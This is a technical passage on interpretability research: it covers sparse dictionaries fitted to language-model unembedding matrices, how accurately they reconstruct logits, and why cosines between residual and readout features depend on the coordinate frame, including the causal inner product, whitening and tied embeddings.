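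He and colleagues usually train dictionaries with 32 times as many features as the model has dimensions. The ratio of features to vocabulary size varies a lot between models. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-2B lists 248,320 rows and 2,048 dimensions, which gives 65,536 features. Google DeepMind lists a vocabulary of 262,000 for Gemma-4-E2B, whose dictionary has 49,152 features. Ministral-3-8B has 131,072 rows and the same number of features.

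Jake Mendel's warning about W_E, that a large enough dictionary can simply store the matrix's rows, applies equally to W_U. Initializing the dictionary with actual unembedding rows adds to this risk because every feature starts as the direction of a single token.

*VASAE* (2026) describes an SAE that deliberately has one feature for each vocabulary item, with a loss that ties the features to token embeddings so that the tokens can serve as names. This SAE trains on the residual stream, so its features still describe activations. If a dictionary trained on the unembedding rows had one feature per token, it would only reproduce W_U.

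A first check is the average number of rows that use each feature. This is at most kV/D, because each of the V rows uses at most k of the D features.

| Model | Rows (V) | Features (D) | Average rows per feature, at most | Rare features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | about 262,000 | 49,152 | about 1,365 | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 248,320 | 65,536 | 970 | 1.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 131,072 | 131,072 | 256 | 52.9% |

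A rare feature is active on fewer than one row in a thousand. Any feature active on only one token's row must be rare, so such features can make up at most 1% of the Qwen3.5-2B dictionary and at most half of the Ministral dictionary. These counts would miss a feature that is weakly active on hundreds of rows and strongly active on just one. A better measure would be the share of a feature's total squared coefficients that comes from the row where it is most active.

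Even so, the Ministral dictionary is more than a list of tokens. A complete list would reconstruct the rows perfectly, whereas this dictionary explains 88.8% of their variance. He and colleagues also looked at the rows for 19 cities. A feature for major cities was among the three strongest in 16 of them, and a feature for the correct country was among the four strongest in 17. Some rows for weekdays and months share features with the rows for numbers. The strongest feature in the row for "July" is one for seven, and the rows for "Wednesday" and "Thursday" include features for three and four, but the rows for "October", "November" and "December" include no number feature.

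An editing experiment on Qwen3.5-2B gives more direct evidence of sharing. He et al. chose features using five profane words and subtracted the features' directions from the hidden state. In all 23 cases where the model had preferred some other profane word to an alternative, the edit reversed the preference. Lowering the scores of the five original words reversed none. But subtracting the average of the five words' unembedding rows, which needs no SAE, also transferred to other profane words. This worked less well than subtracting the feature directions on Qwen3.5-2B, but better on the 0.8B and 9B models.

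Many features fall between a single token and a broad concept. One covers "Error", "error", "_error", "ERROR" and a Japanese equivalent. It is effectively a feature for one word, but it is still useful because W_U has a separate row for each spelling. *Learning to Read Out* (He et al.), which fits a single dictionary to many checkpoints of a model, points out that a readout feature identifies a group of tokens as well as a direction. A principal component gives only a direction, because nearly every row has some component along it.

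#### The price of a wider dictionary

For Qwen3.5-9B, increasing the dictionary from 65,536 to 131,072 features while keeping k at 256 raised the explained variance from 76.1% to 85.7%, but it also raised the share of rare features from 6.1% to 29.2%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from features that apply to very few tokens.

A smaller k makes each row easier to read but leaves more features unused. In one set of runs on Qwen3.5-2B with 32,768 features, about 4% of the features were never active at k = 256, about half at k = 64, and 69% at k = 32.

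A researcher who wants a shorter code has to train a new dictionary, because the coefficients reconstruct each row together. On Gemma-4-E4B, a dictionary trained with k = 256 explained 83% of the variance. Keeping only the largest 64 coefficients of each row after training reduced this to 11%, and raising k to 384 reduced it to 68%.

### How accurately the features reproduce logit differences

To test the method, He and colleagues reconstructed 8,009 logit differences in six models without the residual. They counted a difference as covered if the reconstruction had the same sign as the true difference and was off by less than half its size. They excluded Gemma-4 from this comparison because it applies a nonlinear function to its logits. Two of the six models are versions of Qwen and Llama trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

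The baselines for SRP are six simpler ways to approximate the same rows, including averages of neighbouring rows, clusters of rows and principal components. The strongest baseline was usually a ridge regression on the 128 nearest rows. The table also gives two results for each W_U rebuilt by replacing every row with its SAE reconstruction.

| Model | Covered by SRP | Covered by best alternative | Row variance explained | Top token unchanged in rebuilt W_U |
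|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 75.4% | 66.5% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 78.0% | 62.5% | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.2% | 63.9% | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 77.7% | 64.8% | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.6% | 57.9% | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 75.1% | 62.4% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | – | – | 82.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | – | – | 83.4% | 33.3% |

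SRP's coverage ranges from 71.6% to 81.2%, 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points above the best alternative for each model. Its median relative error is 10.1%, compared with 28.9% for the ridge regression, and it favours the right token 92.6% of the time.

The assignment of features to tokens matters. When He and colleagues kept the directions for Qwen3.5-2B but shuffled the codes among the rows, coverage fell from 77% to 8%. SRP's lead over the alternatives may not come entirely from sparse features, because SRP trains with a loss on actual logits, which ordinary clustering lacks.

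Most failures occur when the model gives two tokens nearly equal logits. The average absolute error is between 0.64 and 0.71 logits regardless of how far apart the two tokens' logits are. An error of this size hardly matters to a difference of 20 logits but can reverse a difference of 0.5, so coverage rises from 23% for the smallest differences to 97% for the largest. In tests on five Qwen and Gemma models, the reconstruction preserved the top token's lead over the fifth-ranked token 94% of the time, and its lead over the runner-up 82% of the time. This weakness matters because researchers often want to explain close decisions.

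### Gemma-4-E2B and the limits of explained variance

The SAE explains 83.4% of the variance in Gemma-4-E2B's unembedding rows, about as much as for Qwen3.5-9B. But the rebuilt matrix gives the same top token as the original on only 33% of hidden states, compared with 90% for Qwen. A smaller dictionary for Gemma-4-E2B, with half the features and k = 128, explains only 71.4% of the variance but preserves the top token on 62% of states. Choosing between the two Gemma dictionaries by explained variance would therefore have selected the one that preserves the top token less often.

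Neither the nonlinear function that Gemma-4 applies to its logits nor its tied matrices can alone explain the failure. The function preserves the order of the logits, so it cannot change which token comes first. Qwen3.5-2B also has tied matrices and does not have this problem.

The training losses may explain this. To remain the top token, a token must have a higher logit than some 262,000 others. If only one row in 100,000 produced a logit that was too high by enough, two or three tokens would overtake the right one. The row loss is an average over all rows, so these few errors barely change it. The logit loss covers only the right token, so nothing in the training directly penalizes a wrong token for overtaking it. Results for selected pairs of tokens fit this explanation, since comparing two tokens cannot show whether a third has overtaken both. On a held-out set of logit differences,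 the Gemma-4-E2B reconstruction still gave the right token the higher logit 91% of the time.

One could test this by listing the tokens that wrongly rank first and checking whether the same few recur. If they do, a loss that also penalizes high-scoring wrong tokens should help.

In the notes to their released dictionaries, He and colleagues warn that high explained variance alone does not justify claims about features. They recommend checking each score's sign and residual, and withholding the explanation if the check fails. This protects readers from a bad explanation of a single comparison, even when the rebuilt matrix is poor overall.

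### Where the word sense comes from

The single row for "bug" combines both meanings of the word, and "bug" is among the top tokens of the mosquito, crash and defect features.

Which of these features contributes most in a given sentence depends on the hidden state. Suppose "bug" had just two features, software with coefficient 3 and insects with coefficient 2, and ignore the mean row and the residual. The contributions might then look like this:

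| Context | h · d for software | h · d for insects | Contributions | Logit of "bug" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer's report | 4 | 1 | 12 and 2 | 14 |
| A child in a garden | 1 | 4 | 3 and 8 | 11 |

Both rows of the table use the same coefficients. Only the hidden state differs, and that difference shifts most of the score from one feature to the other.

He and colleagues tested whether such shifts identify a word's sense in sentences they had not used to choose the features. They took 20 ambiguous words from CoarseWSD-20, a collection of sentences labelled with the sense of a target word. They put each sentence into a fixed prompt template and split the target word's logit at the end of the prompt into feature contributions. For each sense, they used the training sentences to find the eight features whose contributions differed most between that sense and the others. They then assigned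 each test sentence to the sense whose eight features had the largest total contribution.

| Balanced accuracy | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Same method, shuffled training labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| All feature contributions | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| Full hidden state | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |

Balanced accuracy gives every sense of a word equal weight. The Llama model was tested on only the 13 words that are single tokens in its vocabulary. The test did not require the target word to be a likely prediction, and the word's median rank was 10 on Qwen3.5-9B but 1,131 on the Llama model.

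The full hidden state gives the best result for every model, as it should if the information about the sense comes from there. The scoring confirms it. Before adding up the contributions, He and colleagues rescaled each one by its mean and standard deviation over the training sentences for that word. Let p be h · d_i, with mean m and standard deviation s. The contribution is zp, and because the coefficient z is positive and the same in every sentence,

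(zp − zm) / (zs) = (p − m) / s

The coefficient cancels, so the dictionary contributes only a choice of feature directions. The word's row uses at most 256 features, and the training sentences determine which eight of them are used for each sense.

The low scores with shuffled labels rule out a lucky selection, but a stricter control would replace the readout directions with random ones. Projections of the hidden state onto random directions also carry information about it, so they might separate the senses fairly well too. Random directions would not come with groups of tokens that a person can read, as the readout directions do. For "memory", for example, features about recall contribute more in a sentence about human memory, and a feature for RAM contributes more in a sentence about computers.

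## Why directions from the two spaces cannot be compared by their raw angle

A change of coordinates can turn any positive cosine between a residual feature and a readout feature into any other value between 0 and 1 without changing the model's predictions. A high cosine therefore doesn't by itself show that the two SAEs found the same concept.

### Different vectors, same logits

Take any invertible d × d matrix A, and replace every unembedding row w and every final hidden state h as follows:

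w → Aw and h → A⁻ᵀh

Here A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. The logit h · w becomes

(A⁻ᵀh) · (Aw) = hᵀA⁻¹Aw = h · w

All logits and probabilities stay the same. Park and colleagues point out that the training objective depends on rows and states only through these probabilities, so it has the same value for every A. The optimizer can still make some choices of A more likely than others, as a later section explains. Each A gives a different frame, a set of coordinates for writing down the same model.

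A rotation is its own inverse transpose, so it turns rows and states together and preserves every angle. Stretching can change the angles between rows and states, because an A that doubles the rows along one axis has to halve the states along it.

### Folding the gain into the unembedding

Stretching of this kind happens in ordinary code. Once the final normalization has rescaled the residual-stream vector to a vector n, most models multiply each entry of n by a learned number, called the gain. If g is the list of gains and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, the logit is

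(g ⊙ n) · w = n · (g ⊙ w)

The gain can therefore stay in the normalization, or software can "fold" it into W_U by multiplying every row by g. With a gain of (3, 1), folding has this effect on two rows:

| | Gain in the normalization | Gain folded into W_U |
|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state for n = (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| First row | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Second row | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Logits | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
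| Cosine between the rows | 0 | 0.8 |

Both versions produce the same logits for every state, even though the two rows are at right angles in one and nearly parallel in the other.

In TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` by default folds the gain into W_U and subtracts the mean row, while `from_pretrained_no_processing` does neither. Other loaders and newer versions may behave differently, so it is worth comparing the loaded matrix with the original checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* (He et al.) takes Pythia's rows directly from the checkpoint, which keeps the gain separate. A dictionary trained on TransformerLens's default rows would be in a different frame from the paper's, even though both describe the same model. In a tied model, the folded W_U also no longer equals W_E.

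Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding, as when subtracting the mean row, shifts all logits equally. This leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the cosines between rows. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding (5, 5) to both gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), which have a cosine of 0.98.

In models such as Gemma-4, however, which apply a nonlinear cap to the logits before the softmax, adding a constant to all logits before the cap can change the probabilities. Multiplying rows by A and states by A⁻ᵀ still leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it preserves each logit.

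### The reconstruction error does change

Suppose an SAE has learned directions for the rows in one frame. Multiplying every direction by A gives a dictionary for the new frame, and each row can keep its old sparse code. But the reconstruction errors can change size, because an error r becomes Ar. With the gain of (3, 1), an error of (0.1, 0) becomes (0.3, 0), and its square grows from 0.01 to 0.09, while an error of (0, 0.1) stays the same. Training an SAE on the folded rows therefore penalizes an error in the first coordinate nine times as heavily as training on the original rows.

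Scaling each row to unit length before training doesn't undo this. The first coordinate supplies half the squared length of the row (1, 1) but nine tenths of the squared length of (3, 1). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule that the squared error stays the same for all possible errors only if A is a rotation or a reflection.

The stretching in real models can be large. Xiao and Wilson calculated the ratio of the most to the least that a readout stretches any direction, which was 14.4 for Qwen3-0.6B-Base, 22.6 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 79.4 for SmolLM2-360M. On artificial data that was sparse before stretching, the average cosine between the learned and true directions fell from 0.91 without stretching to 0.74 at a ratio of 10 and 0.51 at a ratio of 100.

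Undoing the stretching only in the loss partly restores the score. In a separate experiment at a ratio of 100, the score was 0.48 with ordinary training, 0.63 with the stretching undone in the loss, and 0.82 with it also undone in the encoder's input and the output.

Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs on the final hidden states of the three language models, both with the readout's stretching removed and with it left in. Removing the stretching gave a better reconstruction of the unstretched states in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and sparsity they tested. Leaving it in gave a better reconstruction of the logits in 17 of the 18. The better frame for an SAE therefore depends on whether the goal is to reconstruct the unstretched states or the logits.

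### One direction measures, the other adds

The two kinds of feature also do different jobs. The model multiplies a row of W_U by the state to get a number, so the row measures the state. A residual decoder direction is something the SAE adds up to rebuild the state, and a researcher who wants to steer the model adds it to the state too. If states change by A⁻ᵀ, then whatever is added to them must change by A⁻ᵀ, and whatever measures them must change by A:

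| Direction | What it does | How it changes with the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Residual decoder direction | Adds to a state | A⁻ᵀ |
| Residual encoder direction | Measures a state | A |
| Readout decoder direction | Adds to a row, so it measures a state | A |
| Readout encoder direction | Measures a row | A⁻ᵀ |

A readout feature's decoder direction is therefore more like a residual *encoder* direction than a residual decoder direction. If the readout decoder and residual encoder directions are parallel in one frame, they are parallel in every frame, but any other angle between them depends on the frame.

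Yao and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for turning a measuring direction into the matching direction to add works in every frame, except the rule that sends everything to zero. Reusing the same numbers, for instance, fails in the example with the gain. Before folding, this rule pairs the measuring direction (1, 1) with the added direction (1, 1). Folding changes the measuring direction to (3, 1), so the rule gives (3, 1), but the added direction has become (1/3, 1). Matching the two kinds of direction requires choosing an inner product, which is a way of measuring lengths and angles, and the choice needs a justification from outside the algebra.

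### Choosing an inner product by meaning

Park and colleagues justify their choice by what the directions mean. They start with concepts with two values, such as male⇒female, and pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". If the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on all point the same way, that shared direction is the concept's unembedding direction, γ_W. It measures the concept in the sense that, given that the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are a positive multiple of h · γ_W.

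The same concept has a second direction among the final hidden states, which Park and colleagues call embeddings. "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," should produce states that differ in the odds of male versus female words but not, for example, in the odds of French versus English words. The direction of the difference between these states is the embedding direction, λ_W.

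The framework depends on which concepts can vary independently. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian don't, because no word can be French and Russian at once. Adding λ_W to a state should raise the odds of W and leave every causally separable concept Z alone, which means

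λ_W · γ_W > 0 and λ_W · γ_Z = 0

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, adopts the same two requirements under the names "attribute activation" and "causal selectivity".

A causal inner product is one that makes the unembedding directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. If a symmetric positive definite matrix M represents it, then γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0 for each such pair, so the vector Mγ_W meets both requirements on λ_W. It is the only direction that does if there are d − 1 other concepts, each separable from W, whose directions together with γ_W span the whole space. So M maps each concept's unembedding direction to its embedding direction.

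To find M, Park and colleagues assume that if one picks a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value for one concept says nothing about its value for a separable one. Learning that the word is French shouldn't reveal whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, M can be the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows:

λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W

#### A worked example

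Suppose the rows have covariance diag(16, 1), so they vary far more along the first axis than along the second. Let concept W have the unembedding direction (4, 1) and a separable concept Z have (4, −1). Dividing by the variances gives the embedding direction of W:

λ_W = (4/16, 1/1) = (0.25, 1)

Matching directions by raw cosine would pick the wrong pair. The directions (4, 1) and (0.25, 1) belong to the same concept but have a cosine of 0.47, lower than the 0.88 between the unembedding directions of W and Z, which belong to unrelated concepts.

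The difference also matters for steering. Adding (4, 1) to the state changes the measurement of W by 17 and that of Z by 15. Adding (0.25, 1) changes the measurement of W by 2 and leaves that of Z unchanged.

Whitening puts directions from both spaces into one frame. It multiplies unembedding rows by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) and residual-stream states by Cov(γ)^(1/2), which is the earlier invariance with a particular choice of A. Both directions of W become (1, 1), and the unembedding direction of Z becomes (1, −1), which is at a right angle to them.

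This agreement would mean little for a single concept, because whenever a measuring direction and an added direction have a positive dot product, some inner product makes them coincide. The framework's claim is stronger because the same matrix has to make the two directions coincide for every concept.

### What the experiments found

Park and colleagues tested the framework on Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They collected word pairs for 27 concepts, with between 4 and 63 pairs each. Of these, 22 came from a standard set of analogies, four were pairs of languages, and one contrasted common words with rare synonyms.

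For 26 of the 27 concepts, the difference between the words in a pair aligned much better with the average difference for the concept's other pairs than differences between random words did. The exception was thing⇒part ("bus" and "seats"). Under the causal inner product, most concepts were nearly at right angles to each other. The larger inner products were mostly between concepts in the same group, such as the ten about verb forms or the four about languages.

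The ordinary Euclidean inner product did surprisingly well on LLaMA-2. Its clearest failure was that the frequency concept overlapped with many concepts it should have been separable from. It also gave English⇒French a low overlap with French⇒German, although both involve French, while the causal inner product gave a high one. On Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product still reflected the concepts' meanings. Park and colleagues suggest that the Euclidean one may have failed there because of Gemma's tied matrices.

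Next they checked whether unembedding directions can measure a concept in real text. They took 218 French and 214 Spanish Wikipedia passages and computed the dot product of each passage's final hidden state with the French⇒Spanish direction. French passages tended to score below zero and Spanish ones above it, while the male⇒female direction didn't separate the two languages.

Finally, they added λ_W, the male⇒female direction, to the states of 15 prompts that LLaMA-2 would complete with "king". After "Long live the", the top prediction became "queen" at strength 0.2, and "king" was no longer in the top five at 0.3. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word at strength 0.4 was "woman", with "queen" second. The log-odds of "King" against "king" barely changed.

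The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks. The intervention comes after the last layer, where logits are linear in the state, so adding αλ_W changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by exactly

α λ_W · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

in every context. This number is a causal inner product between a concept direction and a word difference, the same kind of quantity that Park and colleagues had already measured between concepts. The passages from Wikipedia are more informative because they involve states the model produced by itself, but they test only γ_W. A direct test of λ_W would compare it with the actual difference between the states for "He is the monarch" and "She is the monarch". Park and colleagues used the inverse covariance instead, because pairs of prompts that change exactly one concept are hard to find.

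### Do right angles prove anything?

In high dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles. The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 for LLaMA-2. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that whitening makes this worse by pushing the unembedding rows as close to mutually orthogonal as possible. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, all the rows could end up exactly orthogonal, and the predicted geometry would hold even for arbitrary categories.

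Real vocabularies are much larger than d, so Golechha and colleagues tried it on real data. Their main target was *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.), a follow-up that applies the framework to categories and hierarchies and estimates directions for more than 900 concepts, such as "is an animal". Using the original code, they replaced the animals with invented categories of unrelated words, one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The plots looked much the same, and so did those for an untrained unembedding matrix.

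They also expected words for joy to score negatively on a direction for sadness, but the scores spread around zero. This second result is easier to dispute, because joy and sadness may well vary independently. For example, the context "At the funeral I felt a strange mix of" makes words for both more likely.

The control with random categories shows that small causal inner products are poor evidence that a model has learned particular concepts. But the algebra still holds, because adding Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W has little effect on Z whenever the causal inner product between W and Z is near zero, whatever the reason.

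Values that aren't near zero are more informative, because whitening can produce right angles by itself. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *When Language Representations Interact* and look for exceptions. They computed directions for all 28 pairs of eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most pairs of directions that shared no language were nearly orthogonal, and the deviations tended to follow known relationships between the languages. For instance, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French passages from Spanish ones. Whitening alone would not produce that pattern, although similar spellings might contribute to it. Steering with these directions shifted log-odds but had limited effect on the text the models generated.

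### Whitening is one choice among several

Requiring right angles doesn't fully determine the inner product. Park and colleagues count d(d − 1)/2 conditions on a matrix with d(d + 1)/2 free entries, which leaves d numbers undetermined. They set these to 1 to get the inverse covariance, and say they have no principle for doing so.

For concepts that satisfy the assumptions, the choice of M doesn't affect the direction of the counterpart. In the two-dimensional example, every allowed M sends (4, 1) to a multiple of (0.25, 1), and only the length varies. The choice does matter for a feature that mixes W and Z equally, with the direction (4, 1) + (4, −1) = (8, 0). The inverse covariance sends this feature to (0.5, 0), while another matrix that keeps W and Z at right angles but gives W four times the weight sends it to (1.25, 3). SAE features may not be pure concepts, so their counterparts can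 depend on which M is used, and nobody knows how to choose it.

The covariance also depends on how tokens are weighted. Park and colleagues weight every token equally and warn that their assumption may fail for words drawn from running text, where separable concepts can be correlated. Weighting tokens by frequency would give a different covariance. If that covariance were diag(4, 1), the counterpart of (4, 1) would be (1, 1).

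No inner product on a d-dimensional space can put more than d directions at right angles to each other, and an SAE's dictionary usually has many times d directions. So even if many features were mutually separable, the framework could hold for them only approximately.

Whitening is also not always best for training an SAE. Xiao and Wilson tried whitening states by the states' own covariance. On artificial data, whitening identified the active features better than removing the readout's stretching did in 34 of 36 runs. On SmolLM2, with a dataset about emotions and eight active features, whitening explained 22% of the variance in the unstretched states, compared with 64% for removing the stretching.

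### Concepts without word pairs

Single-token pairs limit which concepts the original framework can describe. "The earth is flat" is false, but its falsehood is not a property of any single token. A pair can also be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a deck of cards. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, avoid word pairs by working with activations alone.

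Their method takes pairs of prompts that differ in the concept, for example a truthful and an untruthful one, and computes the difference δ_i between the activations for each pair. A map Ψ carries the differences into an assumed shared space, where each one is scaled to length 1. If the scaled differences scatter symmetrically around the concept's true direction (technically, if they follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution), the maximum-likelihood estimate in the activation space points along

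δ₁/‖Ψδ₁‖ + δ₂/‖Ψδ₂‖ + … + δ_k/‖Ψδ_k‖

Nguyen and Leng consider two choices for Ψ. The identity uses ordinary lengths, while the whitening map Cov(γ)^(1/2) measures each difference by how much it would spread the logits across the vocabulary. Suppose the covariance is diag(16, 1) and the two differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Under the identity, both have length 1. Whitening divides the first difference by 4, so the lengths become 0.25 and 1.

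The method still requires choosing an inner product, but the choice now affects only how much weight each pair of prompts gets. It hardly matters if the differences within the pairs already agree. The method produces a direction to add to the state but not a matching unembedding direction, so it can't by itself link a residual feature to a readout feature.

### Which representations count as the same

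Yao and colleagues conclude from these problems that any claim that a concept "is a direction" is incomplete until researchers specify which changes of coordinates leave the representation the same. They ask researchers to state these changes, the kind of object under study (a direction used to measure or one that is added), the procedure that produces it, and the property they claim for it.

The cosine between two directions stays the same under rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, but other changes can alter it. One of these is folding the normalization gain into the unembedding, which rescales each coordinate by a different amount but leaves the model's function intact. A cosine of 0.8 between a residual feature and a readout feature can therefore change without any change in the model's function, so it can't be a property of that function.

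The same issue arises inside attention layers, which score pairs of positions by the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. In ordinary dot-product attention, multiplying queries by a matrix and keys by its inverse transpose leaves all scores unchanged. Yao and colleagues cite KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that have identical outputs.

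One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and its angles are facts about those weights. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that anyone making a broader claim should show that the angles recur across training runs. Another objection is that their proposal only relabels familiar assumptions. They reply that it clarifies the dispute between Park and colleagues and their critics by making it a question about which inner product supports the claimed right angles.

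### Comparing the dictionaries by dot product

The dot product between a residual decoder direction and a readout feature needs no choice of inner product. Write d_j for the decoder direction of residual feature j, and f_i for the direction of readout feature i. The comparison is a table with one entry for each pair:

T_ij = f_i · d_j

In a new frame f_i becomes Af_i and d_j becomes A⁻ᵀd_j, so the entry stays the same. It also has a direct meaning. Adding d_j to the final hidden state at strength α changes the logit difference between tokens A and B by

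α [ Σ_i (z_{A,i} − z_{B,i}) T_ij + d_j · (r_A − r_B) ]

where z_{A,i} and r_A are, as before, the readout SAE's coefficients and residual for the row of A. Each entry T_ij is the number of logits per unit of the residual feature and per unit of the readout coefficient. To get a typical effect, one multiplies it by a typical activation of the residual feature.

Suppose "are" has the row f₁ = (1, 1) and "is" has the row f₂ = (1, −1), each with a coefficient of 1. Two residual features have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1). Folding a gain of (3, 1) into the rows changes d₁ to (1/3, 0) and leaves d₂ unchanged.

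| Pair | Dot product, before and after folding | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are" and d₁ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| "are" and d₂ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| "is" and d₁ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| "is" and d₂ | −1 | −0.71 | −0.32 |

d₁ raises both tokens by one logit, so it leaves the difference between them unchanged, whereas d₂ moves that difference by two logits in favour of "are". The dot products show this in either frame, but after folding, the angles make d₁ look like the better match for "are".

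A researcher could also multiply d_j by W_U to get its effect on every token. The readout features summarize these effects by groups of tokens, such as plural verbs. A large entry in the table means that a residual feature promotes the tokens in such a group, not that the two features represent the same thing. A residual feature for French text may have large entries for dozens of readout features.

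#### The final normalization

Residual SAEs usually train on the stream before the final normalization, while W_U multiplies the state after it. The first correction is therefore to include the normalization's gain g exactly once when comparing a readout feature f_i with a residual direction d_j. If the readout dictionary was trained on the unfolded rows of W_U, the correct product is f_i · (g ⊙ d_j). If it was trained on rows with the gain folded in, f_i already includes g, and the product is f_i · d_j.

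The normalization also divides by the current size of the residual-stream vector. If σ is the root mean square of that vector's entries, a small addition αd_j changes the score along f_i by about

(α/σ) f_i · (g ⊙ d_j⊥)

where d_j⊥ is the part of d_j at right angles to the current vector. The part parallel to the vector only makes it longer, and the normalization undoes that. With σ = 10, an entry of 5 is worth half a logit per unit of activation. The table can therefore rank features at one position fairly well if they are roughly orthogonal to the current vector, but comparing positions requires the value of σ at each. Models that use LayerNorm, such as Pythia, also subtract the mean of the vector's entries, so the same has to happen to d_j.

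#### Later layers

The table is most accurate for residual features from the last layer. For an earlier layer, it gives only the direct effect, which is the effect d_j would have if no later layer used it. Later layers may strengthen the direction, cancel it or change it into something else. In "The keys to the cabinet", a plural feature active at "keys" can raise the score of "are" only after an attention layer has carried its information to "cabinet". Its direct effect is on the prediction of the word right after "keys", so the table may show no connection with plural verbs.

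Park and colleagues' framework has the same limit. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that the framework's guarantees cover only the representation just before the unembedding, and that no one has proved that they extend to intermediate layers.

A fitted lens can translate d_j into final-layer coordinates before the comparison, but the translation depends on the text used to fit the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He et al.) fitted one lens on English and another on Chinese, and applied both to the same intermediate states of Qwen3.5-9B. The two lenses gave different top tokens on 51% to 80% of prompts, depending on the layer. To measure a feature's full effect on the logits, a researcher has to add d_j at its own layer and run the rest of the model.

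## How sharing one matrix for input and output changes the features

A tied model uses the same row to look up "are" as input and to score "are" as the next token. An SAE trained on W_E and one trained on W_U therefore have the same training vectors, so any difference between their dictionaries comes from the training settings, such as how often each token is sampled. Residual-stream activations remain a separate dataset, because the layers change the vector between lookup and scoring.

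What the features of a shared matrix group together depends on which of its two jobs had more influence on it during training.

### Why models share the matrix

Tying the input and output matrices became common after two 2016 papers on recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, tied them in a large network trained on a small collection of news text. This cut the network from 66 to 51 million parameters and lowered its test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 78.4 to 74.3. Perplexity on the training text rose from 37.8 to 48.5, so the tied network was overfitting less.

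Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016), in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, gave a theoretical argument. They added a term to the loss that rewards a model for giving probability to words whose input vectors resemble the correct word's. Under idealized conditions, this term makes the unembedding a linear transform of the input embedding. If e_v is the input row of token v and its unembedding row is Aᵀe_v, the logit is

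h · (Aᵀe_v) = (Ah) · e_v

If the two matrices differ only by a linear map, the network can learn to produce Ah instead of h and score tokens with the input rows directly. Tying the matrices therefore doesn't limit the scores it can produce.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee such a map. Inan and colleagues trained a small untied network and measured the distance between the spaces spanned by the columns of its two matrices, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (orthogonal). The distance was about 0.06 when they used only the added term and almost 1 when they left it out.

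Saving parameters is still the main attraction, but model size alone doesn't predict which current models tie:

| Family | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 4B | 8B and larger |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B, 4B | 27B |
| Gemma 4 | 12B, very probably 31B | – |
| OLMo 2 and 3 | – | All sizes |

Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-4B describes the output layer as tied to the token embedding. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives a default Qwen3.5 configuration, based on the 27B model, with tying off. Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified* page lists the 12B version of Gemma 4 with tying on, 262,144 tokens and vectors of 3,840 numbers, so one matrix has about 1,007 million parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 1,000 million embedding parameters for this model, too few for two matrices. The 31B model has 1,410 million. If these were split between two matrices, each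 vector would have about 2,700 numbers, fewer than in the 12B model, so the 31B model almost certainly has one matrix too.

It is unclear whether tying makes a model worse. Lopardo and colleagues cite experiments by Chung and co-authors in which untying a multilingual model raised its average benchmark score from 62.3 to 62.7. But *Onóna* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 142 million parameters had a slightly higher final loss when untied (by less than 0.01 nats), even though the second matrix added 39 million parameters. Luo and colleagues ran each version only once, so a difference this small could be chance.

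### One set of rows, two uses

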